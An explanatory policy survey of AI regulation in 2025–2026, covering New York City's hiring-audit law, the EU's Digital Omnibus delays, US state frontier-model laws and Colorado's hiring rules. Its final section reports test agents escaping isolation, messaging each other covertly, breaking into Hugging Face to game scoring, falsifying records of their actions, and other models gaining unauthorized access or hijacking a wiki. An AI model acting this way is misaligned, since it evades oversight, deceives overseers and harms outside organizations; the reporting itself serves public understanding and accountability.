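A rule justifies its cost only if it works, and New York City has tried one on hiring tools. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants.

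The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If the hiring tool shortlists 80 of 400 men and 40 of 400 women, the rates are 20 and 10 percent and the women's ratio is 0.5. American regulators commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the ratio but not to raise it, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

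For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search for these documents as a job applicant would. They checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, for example because its score counts for more than any other factor. An employer whose recruiters also read every CV can decide that its tool is not covered and publish nothing. An outsider cannot distinguish that employer from one that uses no software or one that is violating the law.

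The same discretion makes the published audits hard to interpret. Nearly all reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that even-handed, or employers with worse results may have stopped using their tools or decided the law did not apply to them. The study also could not test whether the law had reduced discrimination, because nobody has comparable figures from before 2023.

In December 2025 an audit by the New York State Comptroller found weak enforcement. The responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. When the auditors called the city's information line with test complaints about hiring tools, three quarters of the calls never reached the department.

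The EU's Act avoids some of these weaknesses. Adding a human reviewer does not by itself exempt a ranking tool, and authorities can demand documents without waiting for a complaint. However, a provider can still decide that its own system qualifies for the exemption in Article 6(3). The public EU database shows which providers have claimed the exemption, but in 2025 the Commission proposed to stop requiring them to register.

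### The Digital Omnibus on AI

That proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, published on November 19, 2025. An omnibus is a law that amends several others at once. Draghi had asked in September for a pause in the high-risk rules, and more than 40 chief executives had made a similar request. But Draghi also said that the first bans had taken effect "without major complications" and that the codes of practice had clarified companies' responsibilities (Euronews, 2025).

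The Commission's main reason for the delay was that the system for applying the rules was not ready. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had missed their deadline of August 31, 2025, and many national governments had failed to name their supervisory authorities by August 2, so the governments that voted for the delay were partly responsible for it. The lack of authorities may be the more serious problem. Standards are voluntary, and companies can prove compliance in other ways, but Caroli points out in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that the Act cannot work without authorities to enforce it.

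The Commission wanted the rules for uses such as hiring to apply six months after it confirmed that standards or similar tools were available, and no later than December 2, 2027. SMEunited, which represents small businesses, supported linking the date to the standards, while CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, preferred fixed dates. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates. Companies can now plan for those dates, but the duties will start even if the standards are late again.

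Parliament and the Council also added the ban on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, which the Commission had not proposed. They did so after the Grok scandal, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Negotiators reached a deal on May 7, 2026. Parliament approved it on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council followed on June 29. The law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on July 27, six days before the high-risk duties would have started (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

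| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| First eight prohibited practices | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling users that a chatbot is AI; disclosing deepfakes | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI output, for systems already on sale before August 2026 | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
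| Ban on "nudifier" tools and AI-generated child abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |
| At least one regulatory sandbox in each member state | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2027 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The delay gave the software firm behind the hiring tool 16 more months to comply, but the developer of the example model gained almost nothing. Its duties as a model provider already applied, and its chatbot has had to identify itself as AI since August 2026. The delay postponed only its duty to mark output, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS stresses that this extension does not cover the other disclosure duties.

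### What the EU simplified

The amendment narrows the definition of a safety component, weakens the duty to train staff, and reduces the burden on smaller companies. All small and medium-sized firms may now use a simplified quality management system, which previously only microenterprises could do. This reduces what may be a startup's largest compliance cost. Some other concessions now extend to "small mid-caps", companies with fewer than 750 employees.

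Machinery makers will follow the machinery safety law instead of most of the AI Act. The Commission must add matching AI requirements to that law by August 2028, so a factory robot should face one set of rules with a similar level of protection. The amendment gives the AI Office sole authority over most AI systems whose developer built the underlying model. The AI Office therefore supervises the example model's chatbot, while national authorities supervise the hiring tool, even if the software firm built it on that model. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that national authorities also keep their role in fields such as policing, border control and finance.

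The new ban covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, so it excludes cartoons, and it permits medical uses and clothing try-on apps to which the person shown has consented. A provider of a general image generator can comply by taking adequate precautions, such as removing sexual images from the training data, teaching the model to refuse and filtering its output. Under the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), these precautions must reflect the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the risk, including when users try to get around them.

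The Commission expected its proposal to save businesses up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. More than half of this, €222.75 million, would have come from dropping the duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Parliament and the Council kept a weaker training duty, so the actual saving is probably smaller. Delaying the high-risk rules accounted for €68 million to €204 million. According to a March 2026 briefing by the European Parliament's research service, the Commission did not prepare a separate impact assessment, calling the changes "technical in nature". But the delay leaves job applicants without the Act's main protections for another 16 months, which makes that description hard to accept.

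### Too little change or too much

Some critics think the EU postponed its deadlines without fixing the underlying problems. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo makes this case in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). One set of standards is supposed to work for hospitals, police forces and schools, which have little in common. Too few testing organizations are qualified to assess products that fall under several EU laws. Companies that join a regulatory sandbox accept close supervision but remain liable for any harm they cause. A later deadline solves none of these problems, and may prolong the uncertainty for a startup that does not know which assessment it needs. Raposo does praise the deepfake ban for addressing a specific, proven problem.

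This criticism is strongest on the substance of the standards, which the amendment hardly changed, and less fair to the delay. If the high-risk rules had started in August 2026, companies in some countries would have had duties but no working authority to answer their questions. The extra time is useful if governments and standards bodies finish their work, and the fixed dates put some pressure on them to do so.

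Consumer and civil rights groups objected that the EU gave up protection. EDRi, a network of digital rights organizations, called the Commission's package a "sweeping deregulation agenda", according to CIO Dive. The European consumer organization BEUC opposed the delay, the weaker training duty, the end of registration for exempted systems, the concessions to mid-sized companies and the wider use of sensitive data to detect bias. The EU's data protection authorities shared several of these concerns. The Commission replied that the changes would make the Act easier to apply without reducing protection.

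Parliament and the Council accepted some of the objections. They restored registration in a simpler form. Given New York's experience, this matters because outsiders can now see which providers claim that their systems are not high-risk. They also allowed the use of sensitive data only where strictly necessary for finding and correcting bias.

The delay is the larger loss, and for some products it will last well beyond 2027. The high-risk duties do not apply to a type of system lawfully on sale before they start, unless its design changes significantly. If the software firm begins selling its hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version to new employers without a conformity assessment, while a firm that waits until January 2028 must complete the assessment first. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, according to Cooley, but private employers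 could use an old tool indefinitely. Software companies update their products often, so many will lose this exemption within a few years. Until then, it favors those that change their tools least, including any that would need a major redesign to remove a bias.

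## 2025 to 2026: the United States between federal withdrawal and state laws

The United States has no general AI law. Federal agencies apply older laws on consumer protection, civil rights and product safety to AI, and states can pass their own laws unless Congress has overridden them. After President Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the federal government dropped its reporting rules for large models and tried to stop states from writing new rules. California, New York and Illinois regulated the most capable models anyway. Colorado replaced its law against discrimination by AI before the original law took effect.

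### Older laws applied to AI

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, whatever technology a company uses. In December 2023 the drugstore chain Rite Aid agreed to stop using face recognition for five years, after the FTC alleged that false matches had led employees to accuse innocent customers of shoplifting. The Food and Drug Administration reviews AI in medical devices, and state courts hear lawsuits over defective products.

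Federal civil rights law covers the hiring tool. It forbids deliberate discrimination and "disparate impact", the American counterpart of indirect discrimination in British law. The software firm may be liable as well as the employer. Derek Mobley, a rejected job applicant, sued Workday, which sells hiring software. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed his claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent to proceed. In May 2025 the judge allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the case.

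Federal enforcement of anti-discrimination law varies with the president. In April 2025 Trump told agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, which challenge practices that disadvantage a group even if no one intended to discriminate. Rejected applicants can still sue, but without an agency's help they must find out for themselves how the AI tool ranks different groups.

### Trump's orders and the vote in the Senate

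Trump signed Executive Order 14179 on January 23, 2025, three days after revoking Biden's order on reporting by AI developers. The new order made American dominance in AI the government's goal and directed agencies to undo Biden-era measures that hindered it. It also called for an action plan, which the White House published that July with more than 90 recommendations. Most promoted the industry, for instance by speeding up permits for data centers and supporting exports of American AI. The plan also recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding.

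The federal government kept a limited role in overseeing AI. The plan assigned the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to examine leading models for national security risks but gave it no power to compel tests. At the start of June 2026, Trump ordered voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

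Congress twice considered blocking state AI laws in 2025. In May the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of them for ten years. Forty state attorneys general from both parties opposed the moratorium. Senators tried to shorten it to five years, but the compromise collapsed, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Some supporters of the moratorium, including Senator Ted Cruz, voted to remove it once it had no chance of passing, so opposition was weaker than the vote suggests. A second attempt, through the annual defense bill, failed later that year.

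On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). The order contends that 50 different sets of rules burden startups and that some states make companies build "ideological bias" into their models. It directs federal officials to counter state laws in several ways, each with its own legal limits.

| Method | Instruction | Limit |
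|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | A Justice Department task force challenges state AI laws | A court must agree |
| Funding | The Commerce Department lists "onerous" state laws and withholds some broadband money from those states; other agencies consider similar conditions | The laws that created the funding must allow it |
| Federal Communications Commission | Consider a national reporting standard that overrides state laws | Congress must have given it power over AI developers |
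| FTC | Explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state AI laws | A policy statement does not bind courts |
| Legislation | White House advisers draft a law for Congress | Congress must pass it |

An executive order cannot preempt state law by itself. The Constitution, treaties and laws passed by Congress override state law, and a federal regulation can too if Congress gave the agency that power. But an executive order is mainly an instruction to the president's officials. The president can use one to direct the Justice Department to sue California, but companies must obey California's law until a court blocks it or Congress overrides it.

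One of the order's legal theories is that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate business in other states. In 2023, the Supreme Court made such claims harder to win when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in small pens, even though nearly all the affected pork came from other states.

Another theory is that some laws force AI models to change "truthful outputs". The COMPAS dispute shows why this is hard to apply to the hiring tool. If the tool accurately predicts which applicants past managers would have preferred, correcting its ranking in favor of women makes that prediction less accurate. But if those managers underrated women, the correction makes the ranking a more truthful measure of ability.

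The order had achieved little by May 2026. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's list was due on March 11, but the department had still not published it in May, according to the law firm Jenner & Block (2026). The broadband condition cannot apply to any state until it does. The White House did publish its proposals for Congress in March, according to Hayden's *Patchwork or Consensus* (2026). New York completed its law in March and Illinois passed one in July, despite the threat of losing money. The Justice Department's lawsuit against Colorado had more effect.

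### Three states regulate frontier models

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 exactly one year after vetoing SB 1047. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills on frontier models had shifted from liability toward transparency in the meantime.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill was not specific enough and signed it in December only after legislators agreed to change it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Andrews reports for IAPP that the technology industry had also pressed for changes. Hochul signed the final version, which closely follows California's, on March 27, 2026. Illinois followed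 on July 6 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act.

All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeds $500 million. The laws aim to prevent catastrophic risks, defined as risks that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

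| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
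| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

The framework describes how the company tests for catastrophic risks, what safeguards it uses and how it protects unreleased models from theft. No state sets a safety level that a model must reach, so a company can write a weak framework. But it can face a penalty for breaking a promise it has published, which was not the case with the pledges of 2023 and 2024.

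SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines reportable incidents narrowly. The theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

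The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) creates an office within the state's financial regulator that can add reporting requirements without a new legislative vote. Large developers must register with the office and pay its costs.

Illinois is the first state to require audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor needs expertise in the safety of frontier models and must report whether the company has substantially complied with the law. The company then publishes a redacted copy of the report. The version the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, forbids the auditor and the company to have a financial interest in each other and forbids the company to tie payment to the result. The audit only checks whether the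 company follows the law and its own framework, so a company can pass by carefully following a weak framework.

### The example model under SB 53

The example model took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train, so SB 53 does not cover it. However, the law counts any further training by the developer, including reinforcement learning. The model would become a frontier model after another

10^26 − 3.6 × 10^25 = 6.4 × 10^25 operations,

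almost 1.8 times its original training. The same cluster would need about 150 days for this, if it ran at the same speed.

Suppose the developer does this and has annual revenue of $300 million. Before releasing the new version, it must publish a short report covering matters such as the model's intended uses, languages and restrictions. It must also report serious incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and respect whistleblowers' rights. But the state could not penalize this company for breaking the reporting and disclosure rules, because those penalties apply only to large developers.

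A developer with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a framework and summarize its risk assessments and any outside testing. Every three months by default, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. If it breaks its own framework, it can be penalized up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2 percent of its revenue. The EU could fine the same company €15 million or more for breaking its rules on general-purpose models.

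### Colorado's law on consequential decisions

In 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a broad law on high-risk AI. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI used in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. Many companies using such systems would have had to assess the systems' effects regularly, and all would have had to report any discrimination they discovered to the state attorney general. Governor Jared Polis signed the law despite doubts about its effect on the industry. In 2025 legislators failed to agree on changes to the law and postponed its start from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

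xAI sued on April 9, 2026, arguing that the law violated its right to free speech. The Justice Department joined the case later that month. It claimed that Colorado violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. This was apparently the first federal attempt to strike down a state AI law since Trump's December order, according to the law firm Proskauer (2026).

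Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed not to enforce the law against xAI while the court considered whether to suspend it. On May 14, before any ruling on the constitutional claims, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. The lawsuit added pressure, but legislators had been trying to revise the law since 2024.

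The new law removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. It focuses on telling people about automated decisions and letting them respond. It covers the hiring tool if the tool's ranking affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor in it, even if recruiters also read every CV. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* sets out the following duties.

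| Stage | Who acts | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the tool | Software firm | Describe its uses, types of training data, limits and proper human review |
| Before ranking applicants | Employer | Give notice that it uses the tool |
| Within 30 days of a rejection | Employer | Explain the decision, the tool's role and the applicant's rights |
| If a rejected applicant asks | Employer | Provide a way to correct wrong data, and a human review where commercially reasonable |
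| For at least three years | Both | Keep records that show compliance |

If the employer uses the ranking to shortlist 80 of 400 men and 40 of 400 women, as in the British example, it must send explanations to the 680 rejected applicants. A rejected woman learns that the tool played a part and can ask who made it, which helps her begin a discrimination claim. But nobody has to tell her that the shortlist included men at twice the rate of women. The old law's assessments were meant to detect such differences. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, and the new law voids contract clauses that would make one company pay for another's discrimination, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

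The example model's developer has no documentation duties under this law if it sells the chatbot for general use and its terms forbid using it for such decisions. An employer that uses the chatbot to rank applicants anyway must still notify them and explain rejections.

The privacy group EPIC criticizes the new law's exemptions and objects that only the attorney general can enforce it. The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's lawsuit could delay it.

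### Companion chatbots and California's 2026 session

States have moved faster on chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners. Since November 2025, New York has required their operators to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, also requires a procedure for suicidal users. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user every three hours to take a break, and it must take measures against sexually explicit images. China requires a break reminder after two hours, for adults as well as minors.

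California added to these protections with SB 1119, which Newsom signed on September 10, 2026. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), operators must have independent child safety audits, and a child who suffers actual harm from a violation, or a parent on the child's behalf, can sue. This gives families clearer grounds to sue than the general product law used in the first chatbot lawsuits, though they must still prove that the violation caused the harm.

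SB 1119 was one of dozens of AI and privacy bills that California's legislature passed in 2026. Another, AB 1709, restricts addictive features on online platforms for users under 16. SB 947 forbids employers to rely solely on automated systems when they discipline or fire workers. Labor unions sponsored SB 947, while the business group CalChamber objected that its definitions were too broad. The bill's rule on firing does not help job applicants whom a hiring tool has ranked too low.

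Newsom also signed AB 1405 and SB 813, which create a system of state-recognized AI auditors. Connecticut and Virginia have similar laws. Such systems could make an audit requirement like Illinois' easier to carry out, because it depends on having enough qualified auditors.

### The Great American AI Act draft

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would make a framework much like California's mandatory nationwide, with the same revenue threshold and definition of catastrophic risk. It would also require an independent assessment, according to George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center. Penalties could reach $1 million a day.

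In exchange, for three years the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. According to a document from Trahan's office cited by Roll Call, the laws of California, New York and Illinois on frontier AI models would become federal rules, which state attorneys general could still enforce. By the same account, California would lose part of a law on watermarks and its requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data.

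States could still regulate how people use AI, so Colorado's duties for employers should survive. The boundary is less clear for other rules, such as one that would require companion chatbots to refuse sexual conversations with children. Such a rule would govern a product in use, but a developer may have to retrain the underlying model to comply, and could argue that the state is regulating development. Courts would have to settle such disputes during the three years.

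Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn today's minimum protections into a maximum. The three-year limit only partly addresses his objection. If growth continued at the rate the UN's scientific panel cited, AI agents would complete software tasks roughly 35 to 500 times as long at the end of the three years as at the start. Congress could update the law sooner, but until it did, the states could not fill any gaps.

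### One national law or many state laws

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued against a patchwork of state laws in testimony to Congress (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*). He counted more than 1,000 AI-related bills pending across the country. He argued that conflicting and costly rules would weaken the United States in its competition with China, and that California and New York should not set policy for everyone.

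State legislatures passed only about 150 AI laws in 2025, so the number of bills overstates the problem. UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* reports that New York, New Jersey and California have introduced the most bills, but that many of those bills stall. By its count, Texas, Maryland and Georgia have passed the most AI laws over the past five years.

State laws on frontier models are hardly a patchwork. The three states use the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A developer can publish one framework for all three and report every incident within 72 hours, which also meets California's 15-day deadline. The main extra cost is Illinois' audit, which falls on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily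 Herald.

The complaint is stronger for the hiring tool. An employer with offices in four cities might have to explain rejections in Denver, tell applicants about AI in Chicago, keep records for four years in Los Angeles and publish a bias audit in New York City. These duties do not conflict, but each law has its own definitions and exemptions. A small software firm must follow all of them or sell in fewer places. A single national rule for hiring software would help such a firm more than the Great American AI Act, which leaves state rules on the use of AI in place.

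Thierer's point about large states is also partly right. According to Dougherty (2026), Illinois lawmakers estimate that their state, California and New York make up about 40 percent of the American AI market. Developers are unlikely to give up that market or build a separate model for it, so people in Ohio live partly under rules that their representatives never voted on. In this case, though, the extra rules mostly give Ohioans information about risks they share with people in those states.

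Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois would prefer a federal law too. When he signed his state's act, he said that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation, according to the Springfield Business Journal. Blocking state laws before Congress has agreed on a replacement, as the 2025 moratorium would have done, would leave the public with neither state nor federal rules. California's law already lets a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard, if the state finds that standard at least as strict.

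## 2026: safety incidents and the return of binding proposals

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. By September 2026 senators from both parties were drafting a bill that would let the federal government block the release of an AI model. Between those dates, the leading models became able to break into computer systems, and in July some of them did so without being instructed to.

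Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in the spring of 2026, was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic chose to release it only to selected organizations, though no American law required this. Software makers can use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers find them. But repairs take time to reach every hospital and power company, and a rival developer with a similar model might not restrict access to it. In a November open letter summarized by Uuk, European nonprofits and researchers described 2026 as a turning point for systemic risk and named Mythos as the leading example of models with dangerous cyberattack abilities.

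### The break-in at Hugging Face

In mid-July, Hugging Face, a platform where companies and researchers share AI models and datasets, reported that a system of AI agents had broken into its servers over a weekend. It did not know which model powered the agents. On July 21, OpenAI said the agents were its own and had escaped from a test environment, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

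OpenAI had been using tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, although they recognized in their written reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks.

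Some of the test's tasks were impossible because of a mistake, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually been given one of them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, while Hugging Face's own investigation suggested they were trying to obtain the answers. The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 percent of the records METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small. Laws that rely on a developer's logs may therefore rely on records that an AI agent has altered.

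The known damage was limited. The agents accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish the details of the attack and provide $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defense (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*).

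METR's investigation was independent but depended on OpenAI's cooperation. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at the company. OpenAI chose the period they could study and could remove non-public information from their report, though METR wrote that nothing important had been cut without a note saying so. The researchers took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to AI models. There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

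There were other such cases. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during tests. In the spring, OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and used it to message each other.

### The European Commission's questions

In August, a few weeks after the break-in, the Commission used its new enforcement powers under the AI Act for the first time. It asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

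OpenAI and Anthropic had already supplied documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the Commission was asking developers whether their models ran in environments the models could not escape. By late November the Commission also wanted to know how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

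The next step would be a formal investigation, which could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission could then evaluate the models, order them off the market or impose a fine. The maximum fine is 3 percent of annual revenue, or €600 million for a company with revenue of €20 billion.

A fine would depend on whether the Act covers the tests. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters writes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in therefore probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. But DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology companies, points out that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. METR also lists an unreleased model in the same test, so the exemption could apply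 to one model and not the other. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI had not meant to run such a test. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

OpenAI filed a report with the European Commission about the hijacked German wiki. Such reports must be filed without undue delay. The incident happened in the spring, but a Commission spokesperson would not say when the report arrived (The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*).

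### Consumer protection and public nuisance in the United States

American authorities had no federal AI law to apply. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but computer crime law mainly punishes intentional break-ins, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack. The authorities focused instead on the companies' promises to customers and the danger to the public.

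On October 14 the Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic document demands of more than 50 pages each. The demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The marketing material matters because the FTC can act against a company that advertises protections it does not provide. On October 26 the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive act under its basic statute, but it can seek an order that makes later violations costly.

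California went further and sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two main claims:

- **Unfair competition.** OpenAI assured customers and the public that it tested models in secure environments under constant monitoring. The state alleges that these assurances were misleading and that OpenAI broke its own internal policies.
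- **Public nuisance.** A public nuisance is an interference with rights that a community shares. The state argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone with a computer connected to the internet, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escaped agents in the weeks before the attack and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

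OpenAI replied that California's suit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). At least eight states were already suing the company over ChatGPT's effects on children and vulnerable adults.

California is seeking $2,500 from each of the two defendants for each violation. The total would be $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI, if a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, but $5 billion if it counted a million misled customers. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices, and it wants a court order changing how the company tests models. Such an order could have the same effect as a safety statute, but only for one company and only after a long lawsuit.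 The state must also convince a judge that the danger continues despite OpenAI's new safeguards.

### A duty of care and a power to block releases

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The most far-reaching proposal, a bill for the most capable models, was still a draft. Republican majority leader John Thune, Republican Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating it in the Senate (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, citing Reuters).

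The draft has two main mechanisms. A duty of care would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge that decision in federal court.

A power to block releases is weaker than a licensing requirement because a developer can release a model unless the agency objects, rather than having to wait for approval as a drug company does. A shortage of staff at the agency therefore doesn't delay releases, but it may let a dangerous model through. How well the power works depends on what the agency knows before the release date. The senators disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test models.

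The June draft of the Great American AI Act relies instead on disclosure and an independent assessment. Both drafts would override state AI laws to some extent. House plans released in November would keep state laws that are stronger than the federal one. If Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident, for example, a federal rule that replaced state law would end Illinois's 72-hour deadline, while one that set only a minimum would leave it in force. Keeping stronger state laws answers the objection that a federal law would turn minimum protections into a maximum, but it gives companies less of the uniformity they want in return for accepting federal rules.

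The Senate draft would apply to the example model only if the model were among the most capable of its time. It would not regulate the hiring tool directly, but if the override covered all state AI laws, employers in Colorado might no longer have to explain rejections to applicants.

The text of the Senate draft was not public when Reuters reported its terms. Cruz had canceled a committee session on AI legislation that was due before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. Proposals such as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in the House will lapse if they have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

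### The president and the new Congress

The White House prefers voluntary measures to binding rules. It ordered voluntary federal reviews of frontier models in June and adopted a voluntary framework in August. The Washington Examiner reported that President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, on October 4.

Trump's statements changed over the fall. In September he called fears that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. In early November he told Reuters, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Two weeks later, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's bad elements needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". A voluntary review is compatible with all three statements,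 but a power to block releases is hard to reconcile with the last one.

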